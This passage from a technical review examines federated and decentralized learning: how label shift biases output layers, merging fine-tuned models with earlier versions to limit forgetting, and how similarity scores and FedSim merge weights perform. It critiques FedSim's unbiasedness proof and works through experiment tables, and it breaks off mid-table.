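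The loss rises steadily, with no loss barrier, but the prediction flips between merge weights of 0.35 and 0.45. If all the client's ship photos have similar margins, its accuracy on ships falls from 100% to zero over a tiny range of merge weights. Margins vary across real photos, so accuracy falls more gradually. For example, if the client's model gets four photos right by margins of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the peer has a margin of −6 on each, the merged model starts to misclassify them at merge weights of 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.57, respectively.

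The peer can flip the prediction only if it favours a wrong class. If its margin were zero, the client's margin would shrink but stay positive at any merge weight below 1. If the peer's margin for "ship" is −1, the prediction survives a peer merge weight of almost 0.8.

With several such peers, their combined merge weight has to stay below 0.4. Nine peers with a merge weight of 0.05 each add up to 0.45, which is enough to make the client's model mistake the ship for a truck. A client with many dissimilar peers can therefore lose the class even if it gives each one a small merge weight.

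### How label shift biases the output layer

Legate and colleagues found that local training lowers the scores of classes that a client lacks, so peers that strongly disfavour a class are common under label shift. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) shows that this can also happen to rare classes. If a client has many times more examples of common classes than of a rare one, training tends to lower the rare class's score and raise the others, even on photos of the rare class. The imbalance needed for this depends on how similar the classes' features are and how confident the model already is.

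The same paper tested this with five clients on CIFAR-10 after 400 rounds of federated learning. Local training made the clients' models better at common classes and much worse at rare ones.

*No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) compared the layers of models from clients with different label mixes. Features were less similar between clients in deeper layers, and the output layer was the least similar.

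*Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation* (Diao, Li and He, 2023) tested the effect of the merge itself. One client had only photos of aeroplanes and birds, and the other had only cars and trucks. Each client made ten passes over its data per round. Its accuracy on its own classes rose during local training and dropped sharply when the server averaged the two models, which is aggregation forgetting by the before-and-after test. The experiment can't isolate how much of the drop came from the output layer, because the server averaged the other layers too.

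Real data can be nearly as uneven. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) used skin images from five clients. One client had 94.1% of its images in a single class, and another had images in only three of the eight classes.

Ways to reduce the bias differ in who bears the burden. One is for peers to change their local training. The logits-calibration paper subtracts $\tau n^{-1/4}$ from each class's score in the training loss, where $n$ is the client's number of examples of that class and $\tau$ is a setting. With $\tau = 1$, the score is reduced by 0.5 for a class with 16 examples and by 0.1 for a class with 10,000, so the model has to learn a larger margin for the rare class. By this formula, a class without any examples drops out of the loss, as it does in Legate and colleagues' remedy. The drawback is that a less biased model may confuse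 some common classes with rare or missing ones, as *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) notes about its own method. A peer that only cares about its own data would then be worse off, while other clients benefit.

The client can also correct the merged model's scores. The study of skin images tested a small extra layer that lets each client rescale and shift the score of each class to suit its own label mix. In the ship example, the merged margin at equal merge weights is −1, so raising every "ship" score by slightly more than 1 would restore the right answer. This works if the peer's bias is about the same for every input, but it would also cause the model to misclassify some trucks as ships.

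Part of the bias seems independent of the input. Diao and colleagues estimate a client's label mix by running random noise images through its model and averaging the predicted probabilities, which lean towards the client's most common classes.

To avoid averaging dissimilar models, the paper's method groups clients with similar label mixes, and each group trains a model with FedAvg. The server then places the groups' feature layers side by side, and all clients train a new output layer on top. Across different label mixes, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the tested alternatives on CIFAR-10 and 8 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. The final model is larger because it contains every group's feature layers.

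Diao and colleagues also offer a proof that averaged feature layers carry less information about the labels than layers placed side by side. But they largely assume the key step, that averaging makes the features less informative than each client's own. The drops they measured are better evidence for this step.

### Merging a model with its earlier versions

Developers who average a fine-tuned model with its earlier version to recover a weakened skill are merging two models that differ by a single change $\tau$. If the earlier version gets a merge weight of $\beta$, the merged model is

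$$\beta\theta_0 + (1-\beta)(\theta_0+\tau) = \theta_0 + (1-\beta)\tau$$

Merging shrinks the change made by the new training, so the model forgets less but also keeps less of what it learned. This is worthwhile only if the old abilities recover faster than the new ones fade.

Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, aimed to do better than shrinking the change. Their method, Branch-and-Merge, adapts an English-centred language model to another language. It splits the training data into slices, trains two copies of the model on one slice each, averages them, and repeats from the average with the next two slices. The idea is that each copy's change consists of a useful part, which both copies share, and random error. Averaging keeps the useful part and reduces the typical size of the error to about 71%, or $1/\sqrt{2}$.

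They adapted Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to Bulgarian. The scores are averages over sets of benchmarks, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary English text:

| Model | Bulgarian score | English score | Loss on English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2 | 63.9 | 2.042 |
| Standard training | 53.1 | 64.8 | 2.138 |
| Training with half-sized steps | 52.6 | 65.1 | 2.098 |
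| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 2.097 |

Branch-and-Merge and halving the training step size each cut the rise in English loss by more than 40%, and both moved the parameters about equally far. Measured by English loss, the smaller parameter change explains nearly all of the reduction in forgetting. But Branch-and-Merge did better than halving the step size on both sets of benchmarks, with about the same amount of parameter change.

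The English scores rose because the training data included a lot of English text and exercises. When Alexandrov and colleagues adapted another model, Mistral-7B, using much less English material, standard training lowered its English score from 59.8 to 51.4. Branch-and-Merge lowered it only to 54.5, preventing a little over a third of the loss.

They next deliberately merged models trained on different data. To teach the adapted Llama model to follow instructions, they trained one copy on Bulgarian examples and another on English ones. The average of the two copies scored 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English, compared with 56.0 and 67.7 for a single model trained on the combined examples. They suspect that the merge removed errors specific to each language and kept the shared skill of following instructions.

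Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Forget About It*, 2025) merge during training instead of only at the end. Their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging, regularly averages the model with a fixed earlier version, then continues training from the average. Each merge moves the parameters partway back toward the earlier version, and the model can then relearn what it needs for the new task.

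In one test, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, learned mathematics and then law. Merging the model with its earlier version several times gave about the same accuracy in mathematics as merging once at the end, and about 2 percentage points more in law. The combined merge weight of the earlier version controls the balance between the two subjects. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased accuracy in mathematics from 69.9% to 73.0% and lowered accuracy in law from 91.2% to 88.1%. At 0.9, accuracy in law was still about 46 points higher than before the law training, and accuracy in mathematics was 0.4 points below its starting level.

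Kleiman and colleagues also taught models four text-classification tasks in a row. With a 14-billion-parameter model, their method reached an average accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 78.6% for training again on stored examples of earlier tasks. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method was 2.7 points behind a more complex method that combines stored examples with merging. Training with smaller steps and no merging narrowed their method's advantage, much as it did for Branch-and-Merge.

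A single merge with an earlier version can fail altogether. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models question by question, because an average score can hide a lost fact behind a newly learned one. They count the questions that a model answered correctly before a change and wrongly after it, then subtract the number they would expect from lucky guesses. They merged three specialized 7-billion-parameter models with the general models they came from:

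- For Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, even a small merge weight for the general model made performance worse.
- For OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, it made performance much worse.
- For the earlier OpenThinker, merging brought small overall gains but also moderate forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of earlier studies. They merged only two models at a time, while earlier studies often merged eight or more, and their models' parameters had probably moved further apart than is usual in such studies. Some of the forgetting they measured may also be a failure to answer in the required format. For instance, when they tested specialized models without merging, a programming model might answer a question about a US president and then add code, which makes its answer hard to score.

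## How similarity-based weights are set and what they can correct

The best merge weight for a peer depends on the gap between the client's best parameters and the peer's, and a client can't measure that gap without the peer's data. One direct measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one into the other. But Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation for data such as images, and that computing it could expose clients' private information.

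Clients exchange models, and a model depends on its training data. El Hanjri, Abouaomar and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems*, reason that clients with similar data tend to end up with similar parameters, so comparing parameters can substitute for comparing data. Their clients are household water meters that start every round from the same server model, so any difference between two models comes from that round's local training. In gossip learning, the difference also comes from the two models' earlier training and merges.

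Comparing models is not perfectly private either. Listo Zec, Ekblom and colleagues (2022) note in *Decentralized adaptive clustering of deep nets is beneficial for client collaboration* that researchers have reconstructed training data from gradients, and they leave this problem unsolved for their own method.

### Four similarity scores

The FedSim study compares four scores. In the table, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the client's and the peer's current parameters, $\theta_i^0$ and $\theta_j^0$ are their parameters at the start of training, and $D_j$ is the peer's training data.

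| Score | Formula | Time per peer |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse loss | $1\big/\sum_{(x,y)\in D_j}\ell(\theta_i;x,y)$ | 100 s |
| Inverse Euclidean distance | $1/\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert$ | 1 ms |
| Cosine similarity of parameters | $\dfrac{\theta_i\cdot\theta_j}{\lVert\theta_i\rVert\,\lVert\theta_j\rVert}$ | 1 ms |
| Cosine similarity of changes | the same, with $g_i=\theta_i-\theta_i^0$ and $g_j=\theta_j-\theta_j^0$ | 1 ms |

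Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The times are the researchers' rough estimates for a network with a million parameters and a peer with 10,000 examples. Computing the inverse loss requires running every example through the network, which they assume takes 10 milliseconds per example. The other scores need about a million simple operations. Clients in the study's experiments had at most 500 training examples, so by the same estimate the inverse loss would take at most 5 seconds.

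### How each score can mislead

The inverse loss measures how well the client's model does on the peer's data, but aggregation forgetting depends on how well the peer's model does on the client's data. The two can differ greatly. For example, the courier's model is right about its own city, so it perfectly fits the data of a peer in the same city, and that peer gets the highest possible score even though its own model is undertrained. Yet an equal merge with that peer made the predicted time for a 10-kilometre trip 13 minutes too short.

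*Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* proposes *Performance-Based Neighbor Selection*, which tests in the other direction: each client runs the models it receives on its own training data and merges with those that have the lowest loss. This would reject the undertrained model, but it would also reject a peer that could become useful later. The inverse loss in the FedSim study comes closer to measuring whether the data are alike.

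Loss also depends on how hard the data are. A model trained on blurry photos may do better on a peer's sharp photos than on another client's blurry ones, so the peer with sharp photos would get the higher score. With few examples, the loss is a noisy estimate. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues describe how merging with the wrong peers can make the client's model worse, which makes its loss a worse guide to the next peers. Finally, the formula adds up the loss instead of averaging it, so a peer with twice as many examples gets half the score for the same average loss. This made no difference in the experiments because all clients in a test had the same number of examples.

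The Euclidean distance has a different weakness in that it treats a model that has trained less as dissimilar. Suppose training has moved the client's two parameters by (3, 4). From the same start, it has moved the parameters of an undertrained peer with the same distribution by (0.6, 0.8) and those of a foreign peer (one with another distribution) by (4, 3).

| Peer | Inverse distance | Cosine similarity of changes |
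|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, undertrained | 0.25 | 1 |
| Foreign | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The distance ranks the foreign peer first. The cosine ranks the peers correctly by their data, though by a small margin. El Hanjri and colleagues suggest trying both measures because unequal data or unequal progress can make parameters differ in size while pointing in similar directions. But the cosine ignores size, so it gives the undertrained peer a perfect score. An equal average with that peer gives a change of (1.8, 2.4), and the client loses 40% of its progress.

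Both kinds of score also fail when two networks order their units differently. The two courier networks that agreed on every address have the parameters (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), counting incoming parameters first. Their distance is 2.83 and their cosine similarity is 0, although they compute the same thing. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity is more robust to such reordering than the distance, but the algebra gives no reason to expect this:

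$$\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2=\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2+\lVert\theta_j\rVert^2-2\,\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

Reordering units changes the dot product $\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$ but not the lengths of the two parameter vectors. The cosine also depends on this product, so its advantage is more likely to come from being unaffected by the vectors' lengths than from handling reordering better.

When models share a starting point, their parameters may look alike even if their data differ. If two clients start at (10, 0) and move in opposite directions to (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine similarity of their parameters is still 0.98, while that of their changes is −1. Comparing changes reveals the difference in this example, but in the FedSim study's test with a pre-trained network, both cosine scores were too uniform to separate the groups of clients. The inverse loss was also too uniform, because the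 pre-trained network did well on everyone's data.

The study calls the changes "gradients", but they cover all of training so far, including every earlier merge. If a client has merged with foreign peers, its own change therefore includes part of theirs. The score also depends on where training starts. In the one-slope example, the client's best slope is 1 and the peer's is −1. If both start at 0, they move in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If both start at −5, they increase by 6 and 4, and the cosine is 1.

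*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) avoids this dependence by comparing clients' gradients only at a stationary point, where the gradient of their shared loss is zero and the clients' gradients therefore cancel. In the slope example with equal amounts of data, this point is 0, where the client's gradient is −66.7 and the peer's is 66.7. Any $k$ distributions can be divided into two groups so that, apart from sampling noise, the cosine similarity between gradients from different groups is at most $\cos(\pi/(k-1))$. This limit is −1 for two distributions and 0 for three, but 0.71 for five. Reaching a stationary point takes a lot of training, and decentralized learning has no shared model to train to that point. The FedSim study's version can be computed in any round but doesn't have this guarantee.

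### Choosing peers

A client can use a score to decide which peers to merge with, or to decide how much merge weight each gets. The rule for choosing comes from Decentralized Adaptive Clustering (DAC), the method of Listo Zec, Ekblom and colleagues, and the FedSim study uses it with all four scores. The probability that client $i$ picks peer $j$ is a softmax of the scores:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\tau s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_{ik}}}$$

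The inverse temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a client favours peers with high scores. At $\tau=0$ all peers are equally likely to be picked, and as $\tau$ grows the client picks almost only those with the highest scores. Suppose a network has 100 clients in five groups of 20, and a client's cosine score is 0.95 with peers in its own group and 0.90 with all others.

| $\tau$ | Own kind's advantage per peer | Chance that the first pick is the client's own kind |
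|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 19% |
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 148 to 1 | 97% |

The right $\tau$ depends on how far apart the scores are, which varies with the type of score and the task. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues chose $\tau$ by accuracy on each client's validation data, and their values ranged from 1 to 10,000.

In a large network, a client may never meet most others. If client A has never met C, DAC considers the clients A knows that have met C, picks the one most similar to A, and uses that client's score for C. This assumes that two clients that resemble each other also resemble the same others.

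Listo Zec, Ekblom and colleagues tested DAC with the inverse loss on CIFAR-10 photos, with 100 clients and 400 training photos each. Some 70 clients had upright photos and 20 had photos turned by 180 degrees. Two groups of 5 had photos turned slightly left or right. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

| Method | Upright | Turned 180° | Two small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random peers | 58.2% | 46.5% | 55.9%, 56.1% |
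| DAC | 56.3% | 49.5% | 55.0%, 54.7% |
| DAC without borrowed scores | 57.1% | 46.5% | 53.8%, 55.9% |
| Exact same distribution only | 58.4% | 50.0% | 39.3%, 39.7% |

Choosing peers helped the clients whose photos differed most and slightly lowered accuracy for the rest, for whom most random peers were already suitable. With small values of $\tau$, the clients with upside-down photos did about as badly as they did with random peers. The small groups did worst when they merged only with exact matches, since each client then had only four peers. However, in the same test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, exact matching was best for every group.

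### Weighting the chosen peers

DAC uses scores only to choose, and then merges with the FedAvg rule. FedSim also uses them as merge weights. If the client has chosen $m$ peers with scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$, it gives its own model the highest of these scores, $s_{\max}$, and divides all the scores by their total:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{s_{\max}\,\theta_i+\sum_{j=1}^m s_j\,\theta_j}{s_{\max}+\sum_{j=1}^m s_j}$$

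Suppose a client merges its model with those of two peers from its own data distribution and three foreign peers from another. With equal weights, the foreign models make up 50% of the average. Cosine similarity might give a weight of 0.95 to the client's own model and its two similar peers, and 0.90 to each foreign model. The foreign share is then $(3\times0.90)/(3\times0.95+3\times0.90)=2.70/5.55=48.6\%$. If the weights are instead inverse distances of 1 and 0.25, the foreign share is $(3\times0.25)/(3\times1+3\times0.25)=0.75/3.75=20\%$.

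To turn these shares into harm, suppose that the client and its own kind have a slope of 1 and the foreign peers a slope of −1, as in the earlier example of concept shift:

| Case | Foreign share | Loss on client's data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal merge weights | 50% | 33.3 |
| Cosine scores 0.95 and 0.90 | 48.6% | 31.6 |
| Inverse distances 1 and 0.25 | 20% | 5.3 |
| All five peers foreign, equal scores | 83.3% | 92.6 |

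So scores that separate the two kinds of peer perfectly can be almost useless as merge weights. The softmax depends on differences between scores, which $\tau$ can magnify. At $\tau=200$, the value chosen for both cosine scores with FedSim on CIFAR-10, a peer that scores 0.95 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.90. The merge depends only on the ratio of the scores, so these two peers would get nearly equal weight. To hold the foreign share to 9% in this example, peers of the client's own kind would have to score ten times as high as the foreign peers.

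In the last row of the table, the client's own model gets the same score as its five peers' models, so each of the six gets a weight of one sixth, whether the scores are all 0.9 or all 0.01. The client most needs protection in this case, which is common early on. In a network with five groups of 20, a client that picks five peers at random has a 34% chance of picking only peers from other groups.

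FedSim also limits the weight of the client's own model, whatever the data, because it gives that model a score equal to the highest peer score. If no score is negative, a client with five peers gives its own model between a sixth and a half of the total weight. In the earlier calculation with a gap of 3, the best weight was 91%, and any weight below 82% would have harmed the client. FedSim can't produce a weight that high, however accurate the scores are.

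Negative scores can make merge weights negative or greater than 1. If two peers have cosines of 0.5 and −0.8 and the client itself has 0.5, the scores add up to 0.2, so the formula gives merge weights of 2.5, −4 and 2.5. *FedPref* (2025), which also turns similarities between −1 and +1 into merge weights, lets the user set a minimum similarity and excludes peers below it. A minimum would also help when every peer is foreign, because it doesn't depend on how the peers compare with each other.

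### The argument that similarity weights are unbiased

Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues support FedSim with a proposition: with the right scores, the merged model is on average the one that training on the client's own distribution would have produced. Let $P_k$ be that target distribution. The proposition assumes that $P_k$ is a mixture of the sampled clients' distributions, with the scores as proportions:

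$$P_k=\sum_i s_iP_i,\qquad s_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i s_i=1$$

All sampled clients start from the same parameters $\theta$, and each takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on its own data, to $\theta_i=\theta-\eta\nabla\hat L_i(\theta)$. The hat marks a loss measured on a sample. The proof then has four steps. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i s_i\theta_i\Big]=\sum_i s_i\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_i]$$

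Inserting the gradient step gives

$$\sum_i s_i\big(\theta-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\hat L_i(\theta)]\big)$$

Because the scores add up to 1, the common start comes out of the sum:

$$\theta-\eta\sum_i s_i\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\hat L_i(\theta)]$$

A client's sample gradient is on average the gradient on its whole distribution. Mixing these gradients in the proportions $s_i$ gives the gradient on the mixture, which is $P_k$:

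$$\theta-\eta\nabla L_{P_k}(\theta)$$

The algebra is correct. In one case it covers, client A's labels follow $y=x$ with inputs spread between −10 and 10, and client B's follow $y=-x$ with inputs between −1 and 1. The target draws each example from A or B with equal probability. Starting from a slope of 0, one step of size 0.003 moves A's slope to 0.2 and B's to −0.002. Their average is 0.099, the same slope that one step on the target's own data gives.

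### Where the premises fail

The mixture premise is trivially true in the setting of the FedSim study, where clients fall into groups with the same distribution. The merge includes the client's own model, so all the weight can go to the client and its group, and none to other groups. Perfect similarity scores would then only need to identify the client's group. A client whose photos are half kangaroos and half reindeer could be a mixture of an Australian client and a Norwegian one. A mixture is less natural under concept shift, because examples that follow two conflicting rules don't fit any single rule in between.

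The assumption of a common start holds in FedAvg but not in gossip learning, where clients have different models after the first round even if they all begin with the same parameters. In the DAC experiments, the clients also had different starting parameters. Without a common start, the guarantee no longer applies, but performance does not necessarily suffer. In the tests of Performance-Based Neighbor Selection, accuracy was 57.8% with separate starts and 57.2% with a common start, a difference well within the range of chance.

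Clients also take more than one step per round. In the DAC experiments, each took 150, making three passes over 400 photos in batches of 8. If clients A and B train until they fit their own data, their slopes are 1 and −1 and the equal average is 0, with a loss of 16.8 on the target. The best slope for the target is 0.98, with a loss of 0.66, because A's inputs are larger and the same error in the slope adds far more to the loss on its data. The size of each client's gradient reflects this difference when clients take one step, but the difference is lost once they have trained to fit their own data.

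The choice of optimizer can make the average of A and B differ from a model trained on the target's data after a single step. The FedSim study lists Adam for its experiments. Adam rescales each parameter's steps by the typical size of its gradients, so its first step has about the same size whatever the gradient. A and B would therefore move equally far in opposite directions and their average would stay at 0, while training on the target's data with Adam would move the slope up.

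Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues nevertheless extend the proposition to finished models and conclude that the weighted average of the clients' best parameters is an unbiased estimate of the target's best parameters. The slope example contradicts this. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) give a simpler counterexample in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*. One client has only input $a$, with the label 0, and its model always predicts 0. Another has only input $b$, with the label 1, and its model always predicts 1. Both models are perfect on their own data. If the target is an equal mixture of the two, any weighted average of their predictions gives the same value for both inputs, so its mean squared error is at least 1/4. A model that predicts 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ would make no errors.

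The scores must also equal the mixture proportions, and none of the four scores estimates a proportion. In the example with two similar and three foreign peers, the foreign peers' total share should be zero, but cosine scores gave them 48.6%. The first line of the proof also treats the scores as fixed numbers. In FedSim they depend on the trained models they multiply, so the expected value of $s_i\theta_i$ need not be $s_i$ times the expected value of $\theta_i$.

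### What unbiasedness leaves out

An unbiased merge isn't necessarily a good one, because it can still be noisy. Training alone is unbiased, and so is FedAvg over peers that all share the client's distribution, but the two differ in noise. The proposition doesn't distinguish between them. If four clients with the same distribution have equally noisy gradients, equal weights cut the variance to a quarter, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 leave 94% of it.

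Accepting some bias is often better when the client's own estimate is noisy. Grimberg and colleagues also show that the best merge weight is always below the client's variance divided by the squared gap between the true answers. If ten times as much data cuts the variance to a tenth, this limit also falls to a tenth. None of the four scores accounts for the client's variance, so even a score that measured the gap exactly would not give the right merge weight.

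A gap of zero doesn't make a peer fully trustworthy. Chayti and colleagues studied weighted averages of gradients, the setting closest to the proposition, including for clients that have the same best parameters but different gradients before reaching them. If the squared difference between the gradients can be up to $m$ times the client's own squared gradient, the peers' total weight has to stay below $1/\sqrt m$, or one half for $m=4$. Only exact copies of the client give the full benefit, and the client then does best by weighting itself and all of them equally.

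### What a single merge weight can correct

FedSim multiplies all of a peer's parameters by the same number. This scaling works best against conflicting answers, where the harm grows with the square of the foreign share. In the slope example, cutting that share from 50% to 20% removed 84% of the added loss. Scaling can also stop a class from disappearing. In the ship example, the client's model mistook a ship for a truck once foreign peers had more than 40% of the merge weight. Weights based on inverse distances would therefore have prevented the error, but cosine scores would not. An undertrained peer should temporarily get a low weight, but this requires a score that measures how well the peer's model performs on the client's data.

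A merge weight can limit the damage from mismatched units but can't align them. The two courier networks have a cosine similarity of 0, so FedSim would ignore the peer. This protects the client but discards a perfect model that would have scored 1 after swapping two units. A low peer weight also reduces signal fading in averaged networks, but rescaling the units does so while keeping the peer's contribution.

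A single weight also cannot separate the useful parts of a model from the harmful ones. Under label shift, a peer's early layers may compute features that the client needs while its output layer is biased against the client's classes. A low weight reduces the influence of the useful features along with the bias. Scoring peers one at a time misses useful combinations, such as the peers with slopes of 3 and −1.

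In the counterexample of Hoffman and colleagues, the right weight depends on the input. Their remedy gives model $k$ the following weight for input $x$, leaving out a small smoothing term:

$$\frac{z_kD_k(x)}{\sum_j z_jD_j(x)}$$

Here $D_k(x)$ is how common input $x$ is in client $k$'s data, and the $z_k$ are fixed shares that add up to 1. Input $a$ occurs only in the first client's data, so that client's model gets all the weight and answers correctly. The same holds for $b$ and the second client. The rule combines the models' answers instead of their parameters, so a client has to store and run every model and estimate how common each input is in the other clients' data.

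## The experiments with similarity-based averaging (FedSim)

How much similarity weights help depends on how often clients merge with peers from other data distributions and how much of the damage lasts, and neither can be calculated. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues compared FedSim with FedAvg on five tasks and ran FedAvg alone on a sixth. Two members of the team, Ihre-Thomason and Hagander, had earlier compared the same four similarity scores, along with several ways of merging, in their master's thesis, *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2024). An earlier paper, *FedSim* (Palihawadana, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2022), uses the name for a different method, in which a server groups clients with similar gradients before averaging.

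### Tasks and baselines

Each task divides the clients into groups that share a data distribution. The researchers test each client's model on new examples from its own distribution. In each round, a client makes one pass over its own data and merges its model with those of five peers (four in the task with rotated pictures). Most tasks run for 300 rounds. Under both FedAvg and FedSim, clients pick their peers by similarity score, using DAC's softmax rule.

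All clients in a task have the same number of training examples, so FedAvg weights every model in a merge equally. The comparison is therefore between equal weights and similarity-based weights.

Each client also holds 100 validation examples, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and $\tau$. A client stops training and merging after 50 rounds without improvement on these examples, but it keeps sending its model to other clients.

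The experiments include three baselines. Local clients never merge, Random clients merge with randomly chosen peers, and Oracle clients merge only with their own group. The table shows mean squared error (lower is better) for the synthetic task and accuracy for the others. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Task | Shift | Clients per group | Local | Random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
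| Synthetic regression | Concept | 33, 33, 33 | 30.26 | 1494.84 | 9.43 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | Label | 60, 40 | 37.77% | 59.71% | 62.25% |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs of classes | Label | 20 each | 77.08% | 82.73% | 87.36% |
| MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Domain | 50, 50 | 82.22% | 90.53% | 91.62% |
| Rotated Fashion-MNIST | Covariate | 70, 20, 5, 5 | 76.26% | 83.70% | 85.55% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained network | Label | 26, 13, 13 | 29.49% | 54.88% | 56.37% |

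Merging with random peers badly hurt performance only in the synthetic task. In the five image tasks, Random beat Local by 6 to 25 percentage points, even though many of the merges were with foreign peers. Individual merges may still have caused forgetting that the next round of local training repaired, as happened with Pranav and Moura's devices. But the lasting damage was much smaller than the benefit. Random also came within 1 to 5 points of Oracle, which leaves little room for improvement through better merge weights.

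Training settings made a larger difference than that. In 2022, Listo Zec, Ekblom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles in the same way, also with 400 training photos per client. Their Oracle reached 41.2% on animals and 56.9% on vehicles, while Random reached 52.9% and 69.9% in the FedSim study. The main reason is probably the learning rate, which was 0.00003 in 2022 and 0.001 in the FedSim study. In 2022, they concluded that label shift was much harder than covariate shift, and suggested that separate random starts made it worse. With the later settings, random merging worked well under this label shift.

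### Concept shift

The synthetic task is a ten-parameter version of the slope example. Each client's labels are a sum of ten inputs, each multiplied by a true parameter, plus noise. Each group has its own true parameters, and each client has 50 training examples. The losses below are averages over 15 runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Score | FedAvg | FedSim |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse loss | 31.69 ± 3.23 | 14.82 ± 0.33 |
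| Inverse Euclidean distance | 21.10 ± 2.51 | 10.85 ± 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity of changes | 10.32 ± 0.23 | 10.30 ± 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity of parameters | 10.34 ± 0.28 | 10.30 ± 0.21 |

Clients that picked peers by inverse loss and averaged equally did about as badly as clients that never merged. FedSim cut the loss from equal averaging by more than half, which closed 76% of the gap to Oracle. FedSim with Euclidean distance closed 88%. Both improvements are several times larger than the spread between runs, and both appear in all three groups.

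The Random result has a standard deviation of 1973, larger than its mean of 1494.84. Squared error can't be negative, so a few extremely bad runs must account for much of that mean. Even so, a loss this high implies that the groups' true parameters are far apart. A client's model probably has a loss in the hundreds or thousands on foreign data, compared with 10 to 30 on its own group's data. Because FedSim uses inverse losses as weights, it then gives a foreign peer almost no weight. Similarity scores work well as merge weights when the losses differ this much.

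FedSim made no difference with the cosine scores because peer selection had already solved the problem. The study's heatmaps of which clients merged with which are much less noisy for these scores than for the other two. Few peers from other data distributions were left to down-weight, so the task doesn't test whether cosine scores are good merge weights.

The Local baseline is weaker than it needed to be. If a client finds the best fit of a linear model with 10 parameters to 50 examples, its expected loss on new examples is about $1 + 10/39 = 1.26$ times the variance of the noise. (The formula assumes normally distributed inputs, and the inputs here are evenly spread, but the difference should be small.) Oracle's loss is 9.43, so the noise variance is at most about 9.4, and a client that finished fitting its own data would have a loss of at most about 12, far below Local's 30.26. After 50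 rounds of training, the clients were apparently still far from the best fit. This doesn't affect the comparison between FedAvg and FedSim, but a client could have beaten FedSim with inverse loss by training longer on its own.

When the researchers repeated the FedAvg runs with more training examples per client, the inverse-loss and Euclidean-distance scores partly caught up with the cosine scores but never matched them.

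### How a bad merge spoils the next choice of peers

FedSim's large gain with the inverse loss may come partly from breaking a feedback loop. To see how, take the one-slope example and add noise with a variance of 10 to the labels. The client's slope is 1, which is correct, and it merges with two well-trained peers, one from its own group and one foreign peer with a slope of −1. The inverse loss per example is the score, and the last column shows how strongly the softmax at $\tau = 50$ then favours a peer from the client's own group over a foreign one:

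| Client's model | Slope | Loss on own group's data | Loss on foreign data | Preference for own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | 1 | 10 | 143 | 105 to 1 |
| After FedAvg | 0.33 | 24.8 | 69.3 | 3.6 to 1 |
| After FedSim | 0.93 | 10.2 | 134.5 | 95 to 1 |

Equal averaging moves the client's model towards the foreign peer's, so the client's model fits foreign data better and its own group's data worse. Foreign peers then look more similar, and the client is more likely to pick one again. Local training before the next choice partly reverses this. FedSim gives the foreign peer only 3% of the weight, so the similarity score stays informative.

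FedSim still can't protect a client whose peers all come from other data distributions. In the first round of the synthetic task, when clients pick peers at random, this would happen to about 13% of them.

*Benchmarking topology and collaboration in Decentralized Machine Learning* describes a different loop, "collaborator collapse", in which a client that chooses purely by similarity keeps picking the same high-scoring peers and misses useful knowledge that others have. Listo Zec, Ekblom and colleagues found that clients using DAC on the animals and vehicles seemed to get stuck on a few peers in this way. Starting with nearly random choices and raising $\tau$ over time gave a smoother pattern, but accuracy hardly changed, at 45.1% compared with 45.2% for a fixed $\tau$. FedSim doesn't address this problem, since its weights apply only after the client has chosen its peers.

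### Image tasks

The models in four of the image tasks are small networks with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in a picture, followed by two ordinary layers. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for all 16 comparisons, again with the standard deviation between runs:

| Task | Score | FedAvg | FedSim | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles | Inverse loss | 61.62 ± 0.83 | 61.08 ± 1.15 | −0.54 |
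| | Euclidean distance | 59.44 ± 0.66 | 57.63 ± 1.14 | −1.81 |
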